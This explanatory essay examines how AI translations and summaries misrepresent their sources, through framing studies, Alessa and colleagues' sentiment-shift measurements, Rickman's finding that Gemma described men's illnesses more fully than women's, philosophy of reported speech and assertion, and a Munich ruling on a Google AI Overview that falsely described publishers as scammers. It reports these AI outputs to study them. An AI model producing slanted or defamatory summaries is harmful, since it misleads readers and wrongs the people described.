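In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti argued that English-language publishers and reviewers reward translations that read as if the author had written them in English. Readers then forget that somebody chose the words, although copyright statutes protect a translation as a work in its own right. Venuti objected to this smoothness and wanted translators to let some of the foreignness show. The choice of words is even easier to overlook in automatic translation on a social network, because no translator is named.

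Venuti's argument suggests that a system should show its choices when it has to guess. A French version of the library story could refer to "le conseiller ou la conseillère Brook", which is accurate but clumsy. Venuti might well have accepted the clumsiness, but Nida could have replied that the newspaper's English readers never had to think about Brook's sex.

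## Can a summary be true in every sentence and still mislead?

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still give readers the wrong idea of its source. It may leave out one side, put an awkward fact where few people will notice it, or choose words that make a problem sound small. These are all forms of framing, a term that became common through psychology and the study of news.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students given this version, 72% chose the certain option. Other students were told how many people would die under each programme instead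 of how many would be saved. The certain option now meant 400 deaths, and only 22% chose it. Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, so the difference in their choices came from the wording.

The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing more broadly. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular view of a problem, its causes or its remedy. This definition includes leaving things out, which Tversky and Kahneman had carefully avoided.

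### Twenty reviews of a speaker

Suppose 20 people review a wireless speaker. Twelve like it, and the other eight don't, mostly because the battery failed within months. An AI summary of the reviews reads, "Buyers like the sound. They find the speaker easy to set up. Several say it looks good on a shelf." The reviews support all three sentences, but the summary includes only favourable opinions, which make up 60% of the reviews.

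A list of quotes, such as "Great sound", "Set up in two minutes" and "Looks lovely on the shelf", has the same gap, even though it is at the extractive end of Worledge and colleagues' scale. A search engine could produce it without a language model.

Even a program with no preference at all would sometimes write a one-sided summary. If it picked three of the 20 reviews at random, the chance of getting three favourable ones would be

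(12/20) × (11/19) × (10/18) = 19%

and the chance of getting three unfavourable ones would be 5%. So about a quarter of such summaries would present only one side, although the average would be exactly right. One lopsided summary is therefore poor evidence that a system is slanted, but it misleads its readers all the same.

A summary can also include the complaints and still tilt the reader's judgment. The reviews support every sentence in this table.

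| Route | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Buyers like the sound. | Buyers like the sound, but eight of the 20 were unhappy with the speaker. |
| Order | Some batteries failed within months, though most buyers like the speaker. | Most buyers like the speaker, though some batteries failed within months. |
| Tone | Several buyers had trouble with the battery. | The battery let several buyers down. |

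Omission is easier to measure than misleading order or tone, because a checker can list the points in the source and see which are missing from the summary. Changes in order and tone leave the facts in place, so a checker has to judge how a reader would interpret the summary.

*Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the website of the US Federal Trade Commission, proposes that language models lean towards the positive and so soften negative feedback in their summaries of reviews. The best-known measurements give this only limited support.

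### How often the framing changed

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. They counted a summary as changing the framing if its label differed from the original's.

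They also measured whether summaries favoured early material. They split each source into three equal parts and used a program that scores how similar two texts are in content, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle third.

| Model | Framing changed: reviews | Framing changed: interviews | Opening favoured: reviews | Opening favoured: interviews |
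|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

On average across all the models and both sets of texts, the summaries changed the framing in 26.42% of cases and favoured the opening in 10.12%. Most of these models were small when the study appeared, and all are now old. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which the researchers added last, had the highest rates on interviews.

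The study's example shows how hard tone is to score. A reviewer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful for the price, then complained about its storage, connection and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept one sentence of praise, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the same summary as reducing the complaints to minor drawbacks. Another reader might reasonably call the review negative because the customer returned the tablet, in which case the summary matched its tone.

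Labelling mistakes could also account for some of the changes. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that they had sorted GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 500 Amazon reviews and the customers' own stars into positive, neutral or negative, and that the two agreed 92% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini mislabels 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, and the mistakes are independent, about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.08 × 0.92) would get different labels even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the models had rates of about 15% on reviews. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is also hard to label, and this would make false changes rarer. But the study used the longest reviews, which may well be harder to label than the 500 in the check. The rates above 40% are much harder to explain this way.

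In Alessa and colleagues' breakdown for the first four models, the most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Only about 4% of summaries became positive when the review had not been. More often, the models made both positive and negative opinions more neutral. ScienceBlog nevertheless reported that the models tend to lean positive.

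The measure of early material is also imperfect, because reviewers often open with their overall verdict and a good summary may rightly resemble the opening. The researchers tried having the model summarise each third of the text separately, with an equal share of the words. That should have removed any preference for the beginning, but on reviews the rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. The score evidently depends on something besides how much space each part gets.

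Instructions hardly helped with tone. Telling Llama 3 8B not to omit any of the text or alter its sentiment raised its rate of framing changes from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and lowered it from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. Making negative words less likely lowered the rate on reviews to 13.6%, but this is an odd way to correct slant because it pushes every summary in one direction.

### The purchase experiment

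Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a change of framing affects what people would buy. Their 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The researchers chose atypical summaries, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says they looked for "extreme framing changes". The experiment shows how strongly such a summary can affect a purchase, but it doesn't measure how often shoppers see one. As a rough estimate, if the 32-point gap applied to the 4% of summaries that became positive and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect would be 1.3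 points. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on where AI summaries appear among product reviews, likewise acknowledges that real summaries tend to be more measured than the altered ones it used.

Even if the average effect is small, the effect on particular products could be serious, because every visitor to a product's page may see the same summary. But Alessa and colleagues' summaries each condensed a single review, while shops usually summarise many reviews together, and reversals may be more or less common in those summaries.

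The published abstract and the university's announcement both wrongly say that people were "32% more likely" to buy, though ScienceBlog got this right. The gap between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, people were about 60% more likely to buy, since 84 divided by 52 is about 1.6.

The other error concerns a 60% hallucination rate. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the AI hallucinated this often when people asked about the products, but the figure comes from a separate test with no reviews or summaries. The researchers gave models short descriptions of political news from after the models' training had ended, some true and some falsified, and asked whether each was true. The models had no article to consult. The exact figure, 60.33%, matches the average share of true stories that three small models got wrong: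 25% for Llama 3 8B, 65% for Llama 3.2 3B and 91% for Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini got 98% of the falsified stories right, so it was evidently calling almost everything false. The test did not measure how often summaries contain unsupported statements.

### One care record, two names

A model's slant is easier to show when only one detail of the source changes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) did this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender (Mrs Smith became Mr Smith, for example), and discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match. Rickman also left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because a swapped version would describe a different situation.

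Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths. Two were from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. The other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had come out in 2024. The test rests on a definition of fairness that can be written, for a record *x* and any possible summary *y*, as

P(y | x, about a woman) = P(y | x, about a man)

Any given summary has to be equally likely for both versions, though the two summaries needn't be identical. Nobody can check this for every possible summary, so Rickman compared the two summaries' tone and counted their words.

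Llama 3 showed no significant differences in words or topics between the men's and women's summaries. Gemma used 5% more words about physical health in the men's summaries than in the women's, and 8% more about mental health. It used "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women. It used "complex", usually to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men.

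The differences are modest on average, but large in some pairs of summaries. Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". For the same record about a woman, it mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". Another pair described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as "independent" despite "her limitations". Someone deciding who needs help first could easily put the man ahead in both cases.

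Few of these differences came from invented illnesses. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term appeared in a summary but not in the original. Gemma had mostly left out women's conditions or described them vaguely, and someone checking each sentence against the record would find little wrong with "health complications". The search covered only medical terms, though, so it would have missed an unsupported use of "independent".

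Rickman also found problems with automatic measures of tone. One program scored the men's and women's versions of the original records differently, though they were otherwise identical, so Rickman had to drop it. The scores from the remaining two had a correlation of only 0.09. Both rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men, as one would expect if Gemma described men's illnesses more explicitly. Someone may need a summary with a negative tone to get care.

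About 400 artificial case notes gave similar results for Gemma and Llama 3. But the records were only 200 to 500 words long, and both models are now old. The study also didn't test whether social workers would give women less care after reading Gemma's summaries.

### Don't human editors frame things too?

Every summary leaves things out, so somebody has to decide what matters. An anonymous reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that a change of tone or emphasis might be "reasonable editorial judgment rather than harmful bias". Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts that leave little room for such judgment. They argued that a summary of a product review should keep the opinion it expresses, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor overseeing the peer review accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, because there would be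 no point in summarising an interview if every part mattered equally.

So a critic who accuses a summary of slant needs a standard to judge it by, and an obvious candidate is proportion to the source. For the speaker, the favourable share should be near 60%, so the summary with three compliments is 40 percentage points too high. A summary with three comments can't match 60% exactly, but two compliments and one complaint would come close, and a sentence with the actual numbers would be better still.

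Without such numbers, a model that receives conflicting reviews may present a consensus that doesn't exist. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes how language models average disagreement away or let the majority dominate. The models receive all the reviews but lose the disagreement when they combine them. However, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found in *Narratives and Perspectives* that percentages pushed readers towards the majority view in simulated social media threads.

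Proportion is a reasonable default for opinions about a speaker's sound, but it can be a bad rule for facts that differ in importance. If one of the 20 reviewers reported that the speaker had caught fire, a proportional summary would nearly always omit this because it is 5% of the reviews, whereas a sensible editor would put it first. Proportion also depends on what one counts. Counting reviews gives 12 positive to 8 negative, but if each happy customer praised three features and each unhappy one had a single complaint, counting points gives 36 to 8.

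Swapping a name or a party in the source and comparing the summaries avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody has to know what the ideal summary would be. Either of Gemma's accounts of the fall might be acceptable alone, but it is hard to defend giving a man's diagnoses and leaving out a woman's when the record is the same. The same test would work for a news story about a politician accused of misusing expenses, with only the party changed.

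However, the swap test can miss a great deal. A system that dropped every complaint about every speaker would pass a swap of brand names. Some swaps also change what the facts mean. A large donation from a trade union is routine news for Britain's Labour Party but would be very surprising for the Conservatives, so a good summary might emphasise it more in the second case. Rickman removed the records with this problem, which made the comparison fair but left out cases where a careless summary could do particular harm.

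The most direct way to address the objection about editors is to compare AI summaries with human ones, which Alessa and colleagues conceded they hadn't done. They argued that people could never summarise text on the scale that AI systems do, so what matters is whether the bias is acceptable in an automated system. That is a fair point about deployment, but it leaves "acceptable" undefined, and a human rate would at least show whether 26% is unusual. Peters and Chin-Yee did compare summaries of medical articles by models and specialists, and the specialists stayed closer to the originals.

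Knowing how often people slant summaries wouldn't be enough to compare them with a model, because equally common slants can have different total effects. If some editors play down women's illnesses and others play down men's, the errors partly cancel out across a country. One model used by many councils would repeat the same slant in all of them. Social workers may share a slant too, and their notes may already describe women's needs more vaguely than men's. Rickman's method can't detect a slant in the notes, because both versions of each record come from the same note. To compare people with Gemma fairly, a researcher would have to give social workers the gender-swapped records, with no one seeing both versions of the same case, and count the words in their summaries.

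## Whose statement is a summary?

A manager can ask a social worker why she left a woman's chest infection out of a case summary, but if Google's Gemma model wrote the summary, it is less clear whom to ask. The colleague who wrote the case record mentioned the infection. Google trained the model but never saw the record. The council installed the system but may not have had anyone read the summary. All three contributed to the summary, but it isn't obvious that any of them made the statements in it.

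### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the everyday notion of a speaker was too crude, and in *Forms of Talk* (1981) he split it into three roles. The *animator* produces the words that people hear. The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person or body whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. *Participation* (2004) gives the example of a press secretary reading out a statement that a speech writer composed for a head of state, where a different person fills each role.

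The roles apply fairly well to writing if the animator is whatever shows the reader the words. The examples below apply them to three outputs about Mill Lane library.

| Output | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook said the closure "will cost more than it saves". | The system | Brook, for the quoted words | Brook, for the opinion |
| The council will close Mill Lane library in June to save £90,000 a year. | The system | The reporter for most of the words, the model for the sentence | The newspaper for the closure, nobody obvious for the motive |
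| No. Mill Lane closes in June. The nearest branch is Station Road. | The system | The model | The provider, if anyone |

Brook worded the quotation, but the reporter and the system also have a small share in its authorship, because Goffman's author selects sentiments as well as words. A councillor who spoke for ten minutes about children's reading may have mentioned money once. The reporter, not Brook, chose to pass on that remark, and the system kept it.

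The merged answer has no principal among its sources, because neither page told this reader that she can't borrow books in July.

Goffman also described how speakers embed other speakers in what they say. "Police said an arsonist may have started the fire" attributes the suspicion to the police. If a model drops "police said", the police are no longer the principal, and whoever publishes the sentence becomes responsible for the claim. People also add attributions on purpose. The Open University gives the example of the interviewer Martin Bashir, who introduced a painful suggestion to his interviewee with "According to press reports", which let him raise the subject while keeping some distance from it.

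### What "A said that p" commits a reporter to

Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, proposed that "Galileo said that the earth moves" is really two utterances. The first is "Galileo said that", where "that" points forward to what the reporter is about to say. The second is "The earth moves". The first is true if something Galileo uttered matches the second in content, which makes Galileo and the reporter *samesayers*:

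∃x (Galileo's utterance x and my next utterance make us samesayers)

To report Galileo's claim, the reporter has to produce the words "The earth moves" but doesn't have to assert them. The report would still be true if the earth stood still. The reporter is therefore responsible for faithfulness, meaning that the report matches what Galileo said, while Galileo is responsible for the factual accuracy of the claim.

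AI summaries often leave out the words that attribute a statement to its source. "The council voted 7 to 4" appears without "the newspaper reports that", so a heading such as "Summary" has to show that the sentence reports what the newspaper said. On an iPhone, the BBC's icon served as the attribution, so the alert about Luigi Mangione was in effect a false report of what the BBC had said. An answer merged from eight pages may have no such label. Its reader will naturally take "Mill Lane closes in June" as a statement about the library and expect someone to be responsible for its accuracy.

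Repeating someone's exact words can misreport them. Davidson imagined a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish and wrinkled and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. After enough of this, it is wrong to report him as having said there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, because "orange" would be a better translation of his word. Davidson also thought there could be several correct reports of the same statement that differ in meaning.

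Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, allowed reporters much more freedom. If President Clinton describes his economic programme at length, a journalist can truthfully write that Clinton says he'll cut taxes, even if he never used those words or anything they translate. A professor who is asked whether Alice passed, and replies "I didn't fail any students", has said that Alice passed. Cappelen and Lepore rejected the picture of the reporter as "a mere conduit for information". They also gave an example of a false report that repeats the speaker's words. If someone says with heavy sarcasm after an awful philosophy talk, "That was, like, really good", it is false to report that the speaker said the talk was really good.

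On this view, an AI summary can be a good report of its source without being a paraphrase. But Cappelen and Lepore claimed only that each loose report is correct in some contexts. If George says that John leaves for Berkeley next week, you can tell someone who needs a lift that George said John is going to northern California, because you know who is asking and why. A summary at the top of a news article goes to every reader, so one reader's needs can't justify a loose report. A chatbot answering a question is in a better position because the question gives it some evidence of what the user needs.

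There are also limits to what a report can leave out. If Anna says that Bob and Carla passed an exam, Abreu Zavaleta notes, we can report her as having said that Carla passed. But we wouldn't report her as having said that either Carla passed or the exam hall burned down, although this follows from what she said. An entailment checker would accept this second report. It might reject the report about Alice, because the professor's words alone don't show that Alice took the exam. So entailment, the basis of most faithfulness tests, is only a rough guide to what someone said.

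In a later book, Cappelen and Lepore argued that speakers have no privileged access to what they say. If so, a scientist can't overrule a summary of her paper just by protesting that she never said that. Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *What is Said and Indirect Speech Reports*, replied that the claim is trivial if "what is said" has their broad sense, and plausibly false in a narrower one. The BBC's complaint to Apple didn't depend on which sense is used, because the BBC hadn't said in either sense that Mangione shot himself. The narrower sense would be more help to a researcher who wrote "safe" and finds "safe and effective" under her name.

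### Can a machine assert anything?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting something as claiming that it is the case. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* examines an influential view that this involves a commitment to its truth. If a language model can't commit itself to anything, then on this view it can't assert anything, and there may be nobody to list in the last column of the table's last row.

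Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collected the arguments for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. In favour, developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because they are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words. People accept a false sentence in a short story they requested but call the same sentence in an answer a hallucination, which only makes sense if the answer presents it as a fact. When users challenge a claim, chatbots defend it, explain it or retract it, much as people do. Critics argue that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, can't reliably track what a listener thinks, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion.

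The last objection matters most for responsibility. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert things only if the people it deals with can sanction it for getting them wrong. In Williams and Bayne's account of the argument, this requires that people keep track of the entity's credibility, that the entity is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of its complaint button. It arguably meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't assert that the room is at 20 degrees. They think chatbots are like the thermometer, because there is little reason to believe that current ones are conscious or care about anything. Schlangen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that assertion requires personhood, so chatbots produce only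 "loose talk".

Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something like asserting, though she may have only part of the understanding and grasp of norms that assertion requires. They call this *proto-assertion* and place chatbots in the same category, without claiming that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. Marsili has likewise suggested that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This may well describe the machine correctly, but it doesn't help someone who has received a wrong answer, because we don't hold toddlers to what they say.

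Philip Nickel proposed earlier that the machine is a proxy. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the request is his even though she does the talking. By analogy, the provider would be making the statement in an AI summary. Williams and Bayne object that most chatbot conversations have no clear equivalent of the father, because nobody composed or approved the words. They accept that there may be an equivalent in Mitchell Green and Jan Michel's example of a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and endorses whatever it issues. Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma. Chatbots do more than a proxy who reads from a script and is only a conduit. But a proxy who is free to interpret makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks, which requires capacities that chatbots may lack.

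Summaries in search results are closer to the police case than open-ended chat is. The provider has given the system a narrow job, controls which sources reach it, and publishes the result without being asked. But a police department intends to collect its fines, whereas Google doesn't need to have a view about Mill Lane. A summariser also resembles the proxy who interprets, because it says what somebody else thinks, but it does so for the source's writer, who never appointed it.

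Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxies don't solve the problem, because speech creates obligations to particular people. If a friend tells you that a film starts at 8 pm and it doesn't, she owes an apology or an excuse to you, not to the public. Löhr imagines a future assistant that gives a user in Amsterdam a start time that is correct for Hong Kong. The assistant can produce the words "I apologize", but it seems unable to owe anything, and no one else told the user about the film. Löhr would rather broaden the concept of responsibility to include the assistant than conclude that it doesn't speak. That would make sense of the conversation, but it is hard to see what the user would gain.

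A provider may be responsible for a summary's faithfulness even if it asserts nothing. A company that sells a thermometer is responsible if the thermometer reads ten degrees too high, though neither the company nor the thermometer asserted a temperature. By the same reasoning, a provider can owe its readers a faithful summary because it makes a product they rely on. This leaves out Löhr's personal obligation. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, makes the related complaint that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it. Providers stake their reputations on the product as a whole and hardly at all on any one sentence.

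### Three thresholds

If a provider can be responsible for faithfulness, that responsibility might begin with any change of wording, with the loss of the reader's practical ability to check, or with the addition of content. Three earlier cases show how these differ: the quotation about the right to property in India, taken from a true-or-false exam question; the exact paraphrase of the vote on Mill Lane; and the merged answer that attributed the asbestos in one Mill Lane library to the other.

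| Threshold | Quotation out of context | Exact paraphrase | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rewording | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible, unless every sentence is copied |
| Reader can't practically check | Depends on the link | Depends on the reader | Usually responsible |
| Added content | Not responsible, if only the words count | Not responsible | Responsible here, but not for conclusions that follow from the pages |

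A *rewording* threshold is easy for a simple program to apply. It also fits Goffman's roles, since a source whose words have changed is no longer their only author. Making the provider responsible for an exact paraphrase does little harm, even if it sounds unfair, because a faithful text already satisfies the duty. The problem is that the threshold excludes misleading text that keeps the source's words. The quotation from the exam page misrepresents that page, but the provider would not be responsible for it. Nor would the provider be responsible for implying that asbestos caused a library's closure if the system copied "Mill Lane library closes in June" from one page and placed it beside "Surveyors found asbestos in the roof of Mill Lane library" from another.

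*Checkability* is the most attractive of the three in principle because it starts from the position of the reader, who has to trust the text unless she can check it against the source. Jülich (2026) similarly argues in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that automated speech in public debate should rest on grounds that people can challenge, not on confidence alone. But a provider could then escape responsibility for almost anything by adding links, and a link helps least under an exact quotation, which gives the reader no reason to open it. The threshold also depends on who is reading. Meta would have owed a faithful translation of Siddaramaiah's post only to people who know no Kannada. A defender could answer that "practical" should mean what readers can reasonably be expected to do, given how seldom they click. But nearly every summary would then cross the threshold, since people read summaries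 to avoid reading the source.

The *added content* threshold starts the duty of care too late, although it seems to identify the real wrong. Nobody can tell that a paraphrase is exact until somebody has compared it with the original. If responsibility begins only when something has been added, a provider has no duty to take care until it has already failed. The threshold also misses some serious failures that add nothing, such as an answer that follows from an out-of-date article or a summary that leaves out the eight buyers who were unhappy with the speaker.

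### A duty that grows

On a graded view, no single line separates selecting from writing, and the provider's responsibility grows as the system does more. If the system only selects text, the provider must ensure that it copies accurately and includes enough context to keep the meaning. If it rewords the text, the provider must also ensure that hedges and attributions survive. When it condenses, the provider must ensure that it keeps anything that would change the reader's mind. When it merges pages, the provider must check that they describe the same thing, such as the same library in the same month. If the system adds claims of its own, the provider is also responsible for their truth, because no source made them.

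This handles all three cases better. The exam quotation breaks the duty of context, the paraphrase satisfies the duties that apply to it, and the asbestos sentence breaks the duty about merging whether or not the model changed any words.

The duty is better graded by what the provider has left the system free to do than by counting changed words or changes of meaning. A feature that displays extracts can misplace a quotation, while one that writes from eight pages can make that error and many others. The provider knows in advance how much freedom it has given the system. Counting changed words is a poor measure because deleting a single "no" can reverse a finding. Counting changes of meaning has the same problem as counting added content, since the provider would learn the size of its duty only afterwards.

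The stakes should count as well as the amount of transformation. One changed digit in a dose matters more than a free rewrite of a film review. A graded duty is awkward for courts and others who must reach a verdict, and Green and Michel doubt that it makes sense to perform a speech act "in part, or to some degree". They may be right about assertion, but duties of care often vary in degree. A pharmacist, for example, owes a customer more care than a shop assistant does, even when both sell the same medicine.

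### What developers say about their own models

Two developers have published documents about how their models should behave, and they differ on where passing on content ends and saying it begins. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule about text that the user supplies. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, the model should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content. Restricted content includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data, and sensitive content includes erotica and gore. The exception is sexual content involving minors, which the model may not transform even if the user provides it.

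So a model may translate or summarise some material that it isn't allowed to write unprompted, presumably because the user already has the material and a translation adds little to the harm. In Goffman's terms, the user brings the content and the model supplies some of the authorship. But this rule only covers which texts a model may handle, not how faithfully it should handle them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, bears more directly on faithfulness. Its title page credits "several Claude models" as contributors, so here too the authors are distinct from the principal, Anthropic. The honesty norms apply to *sincere assertions*, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not to *performative assertions*, which both sides know aren't a direct expression of the speaker's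 own views. For example, Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request.

A summary doesn't fit neatly into either class. Someone who asks Claude to summarise a trial doesn't take "the drug reduced migraines" as Claude's own opinion, which makes the statement look performative. But she does take it as true that the trial reported this. On Davidson's analysis, the statement about the drug is a second utterance that needn't be sincere, while the unspoken first one, "the trial reported that", is a sincere assertion if Claude can make one at all. Similarly, Anthropic says Claude can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, because the context makes the framework clear. The explanation would still be wrong if it misstated what the card means in tarot.

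Elsewhere the constitution lists summaries among the "artifacts" that Claude produces, separately from the statements it makes, and neither should be deceptive. Deception includes technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature, so in principle the norm covers the three compliments about the speaker. But the norm is that Claude should never *try* to create a false impression. If Claude tended to leave out women's diagnoses, as Gemma did, that would probably not count as deception, since nothing suggests that any model did this to mislead. Anthropic also wants Claude to convey no more confidence than it has, which is closer to what a reader needs, but this applies to Claude's confidence and not the radiologist's.

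### Disclaimers and instructions

Providers often warn that AI text may contain mistakes. These warnings change what readers are entitled to expect, just as "I think" changes an assertion. But Goffman observed that even when we hedge a remark, some part of us stands behind it unconditionally. A provider that puts a warning above an answer still presents the answer as worth reading. A warning that appears on every answer also can't help readers find the mistakes.

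A stronger reason why warnings can't move all the responsibility to the reader is that an unfaithful summary can also wrong the source, and only the reader has seen the warning and chosen to continue. An iPhone owner who turns on news summaries despite Apple's warning accepts the risk for herself, but she can't accept it for the BBC. Siddaramaiah had even less say in whether strangers read a false report of his death.

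A user's instructions can shift more of the responsibility for a summary to the user. Someone who asks for the case in favour of closing Mill Lane can't complain that Brook's objection is missing. Anthropic's rules on harm hold what Claude does unprompted to a higher standard than what someone explicitly asked for, much as people blame a financial adviser more for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so on the client's instructions. If the same principle applied to faithfulness, summaries in search results would have to meet the higher standard, because most people see them without having asked for them.

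She asked only for a one-sided selection, though, so if the model changes the saving to £900,000, it does something she didn't request. An instruction also can't transfer responsibility for something the user can't control. Telling DeepSeek to avoid inaccuracies, for example, didn't stop it from widening medical findings. If the user works for the council and posts the text on its website, the new readers never saw her instruction. To them the council is the principal, and it has to answer for the missing objection and the £900,000, even if it then wants to take them up with the provider.

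## When does the law treat the output as the provider's own words?

When someone asks a court to stop a company from showing a false AI summary, the judges have to decide whose statement the summary is. Their answer often decides the case, because many legal systems are more lenient with companies that pass on other people's words than with those that speak for themselves. A search engine that links to a libellous page may only have to act after somebody complains, but a newspaper that makes the same claim in its own article doesn't get that leeway. AI summaries resemble both search links and articles, and in 2026 two German courts reached opposite results about them within four days.

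### Two publishers and someone else's scam

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop plus *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam, such as luring people into subscriptions, demanding money from customers who had already paid, and changing names to avoid being traced, and ended with advice for victims. A search six days later produced a similar text, with the added claim that the company charged for business listings based on phone calls that never took place.

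The Overviews had confused the publishing house and one of its subsidiaries with other companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning unrelated to either publisher.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. But Google had not signed a binding promise to stop, and the publishers went to court.

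In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, Munich's regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) granted most of the injunction the claimants sought against Google. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the ban.

German law distinguishes people who cause a harm by their own conduct from people who contribute to a harm caused by someone else. A court can order either to stop, even without fault. But the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2018 that a search engine that only makes pages findable belongs to the second group, and has to act only if someone notifies it of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that this rule covered its Overviews because they automatically display other people's information. It also argued that the violation wasn't obvious, since it couldn't know whether the publishers had ties to the other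 companies.

The judges began with the form of the text. A list of results consists of links and snippets, whereas the Overview answered the question with "Yes", sorted its claims under headings and gave advice. None of the linked pages had this structure. The judges attributed the text to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges put more weight on the output's content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The judges said an ordinary search was unlikely to have returned the law firm's warning, and certainly not as the first source, because the warning didn't concern the publishers.

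The Federal Court was lenient with search engines mainly because they can't investigate pages whose authors they have no contact with, and because people couldn't make sense of the internet without them. LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can check an Overview against the pages behind it without contacting anybody, and people who don't get an Overview can still find what they need in the ordinary results. Google's lawyers claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they offered no evidence.

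The judges had in mind a test of faithfulness. Automatic checkers perform this test imperfectly, but a warning that has nothing to do with the publishers is an easy case.

The judges also considered what would happen if the old rule applied. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because the owners had never made the claims. So if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove. This is probably the strongest argument in the judgment. When a model makes a false claim by merging two companies into one, no person wrote it whom the victim could sue, as there would be if a search engine had linked to a libel.

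### Why the links didn't help

Google argued that its links show users where the information comes from and let them check it, and that users generally know not to trust AI text blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that people are normally liable for a false statement even if others could find out it is false.

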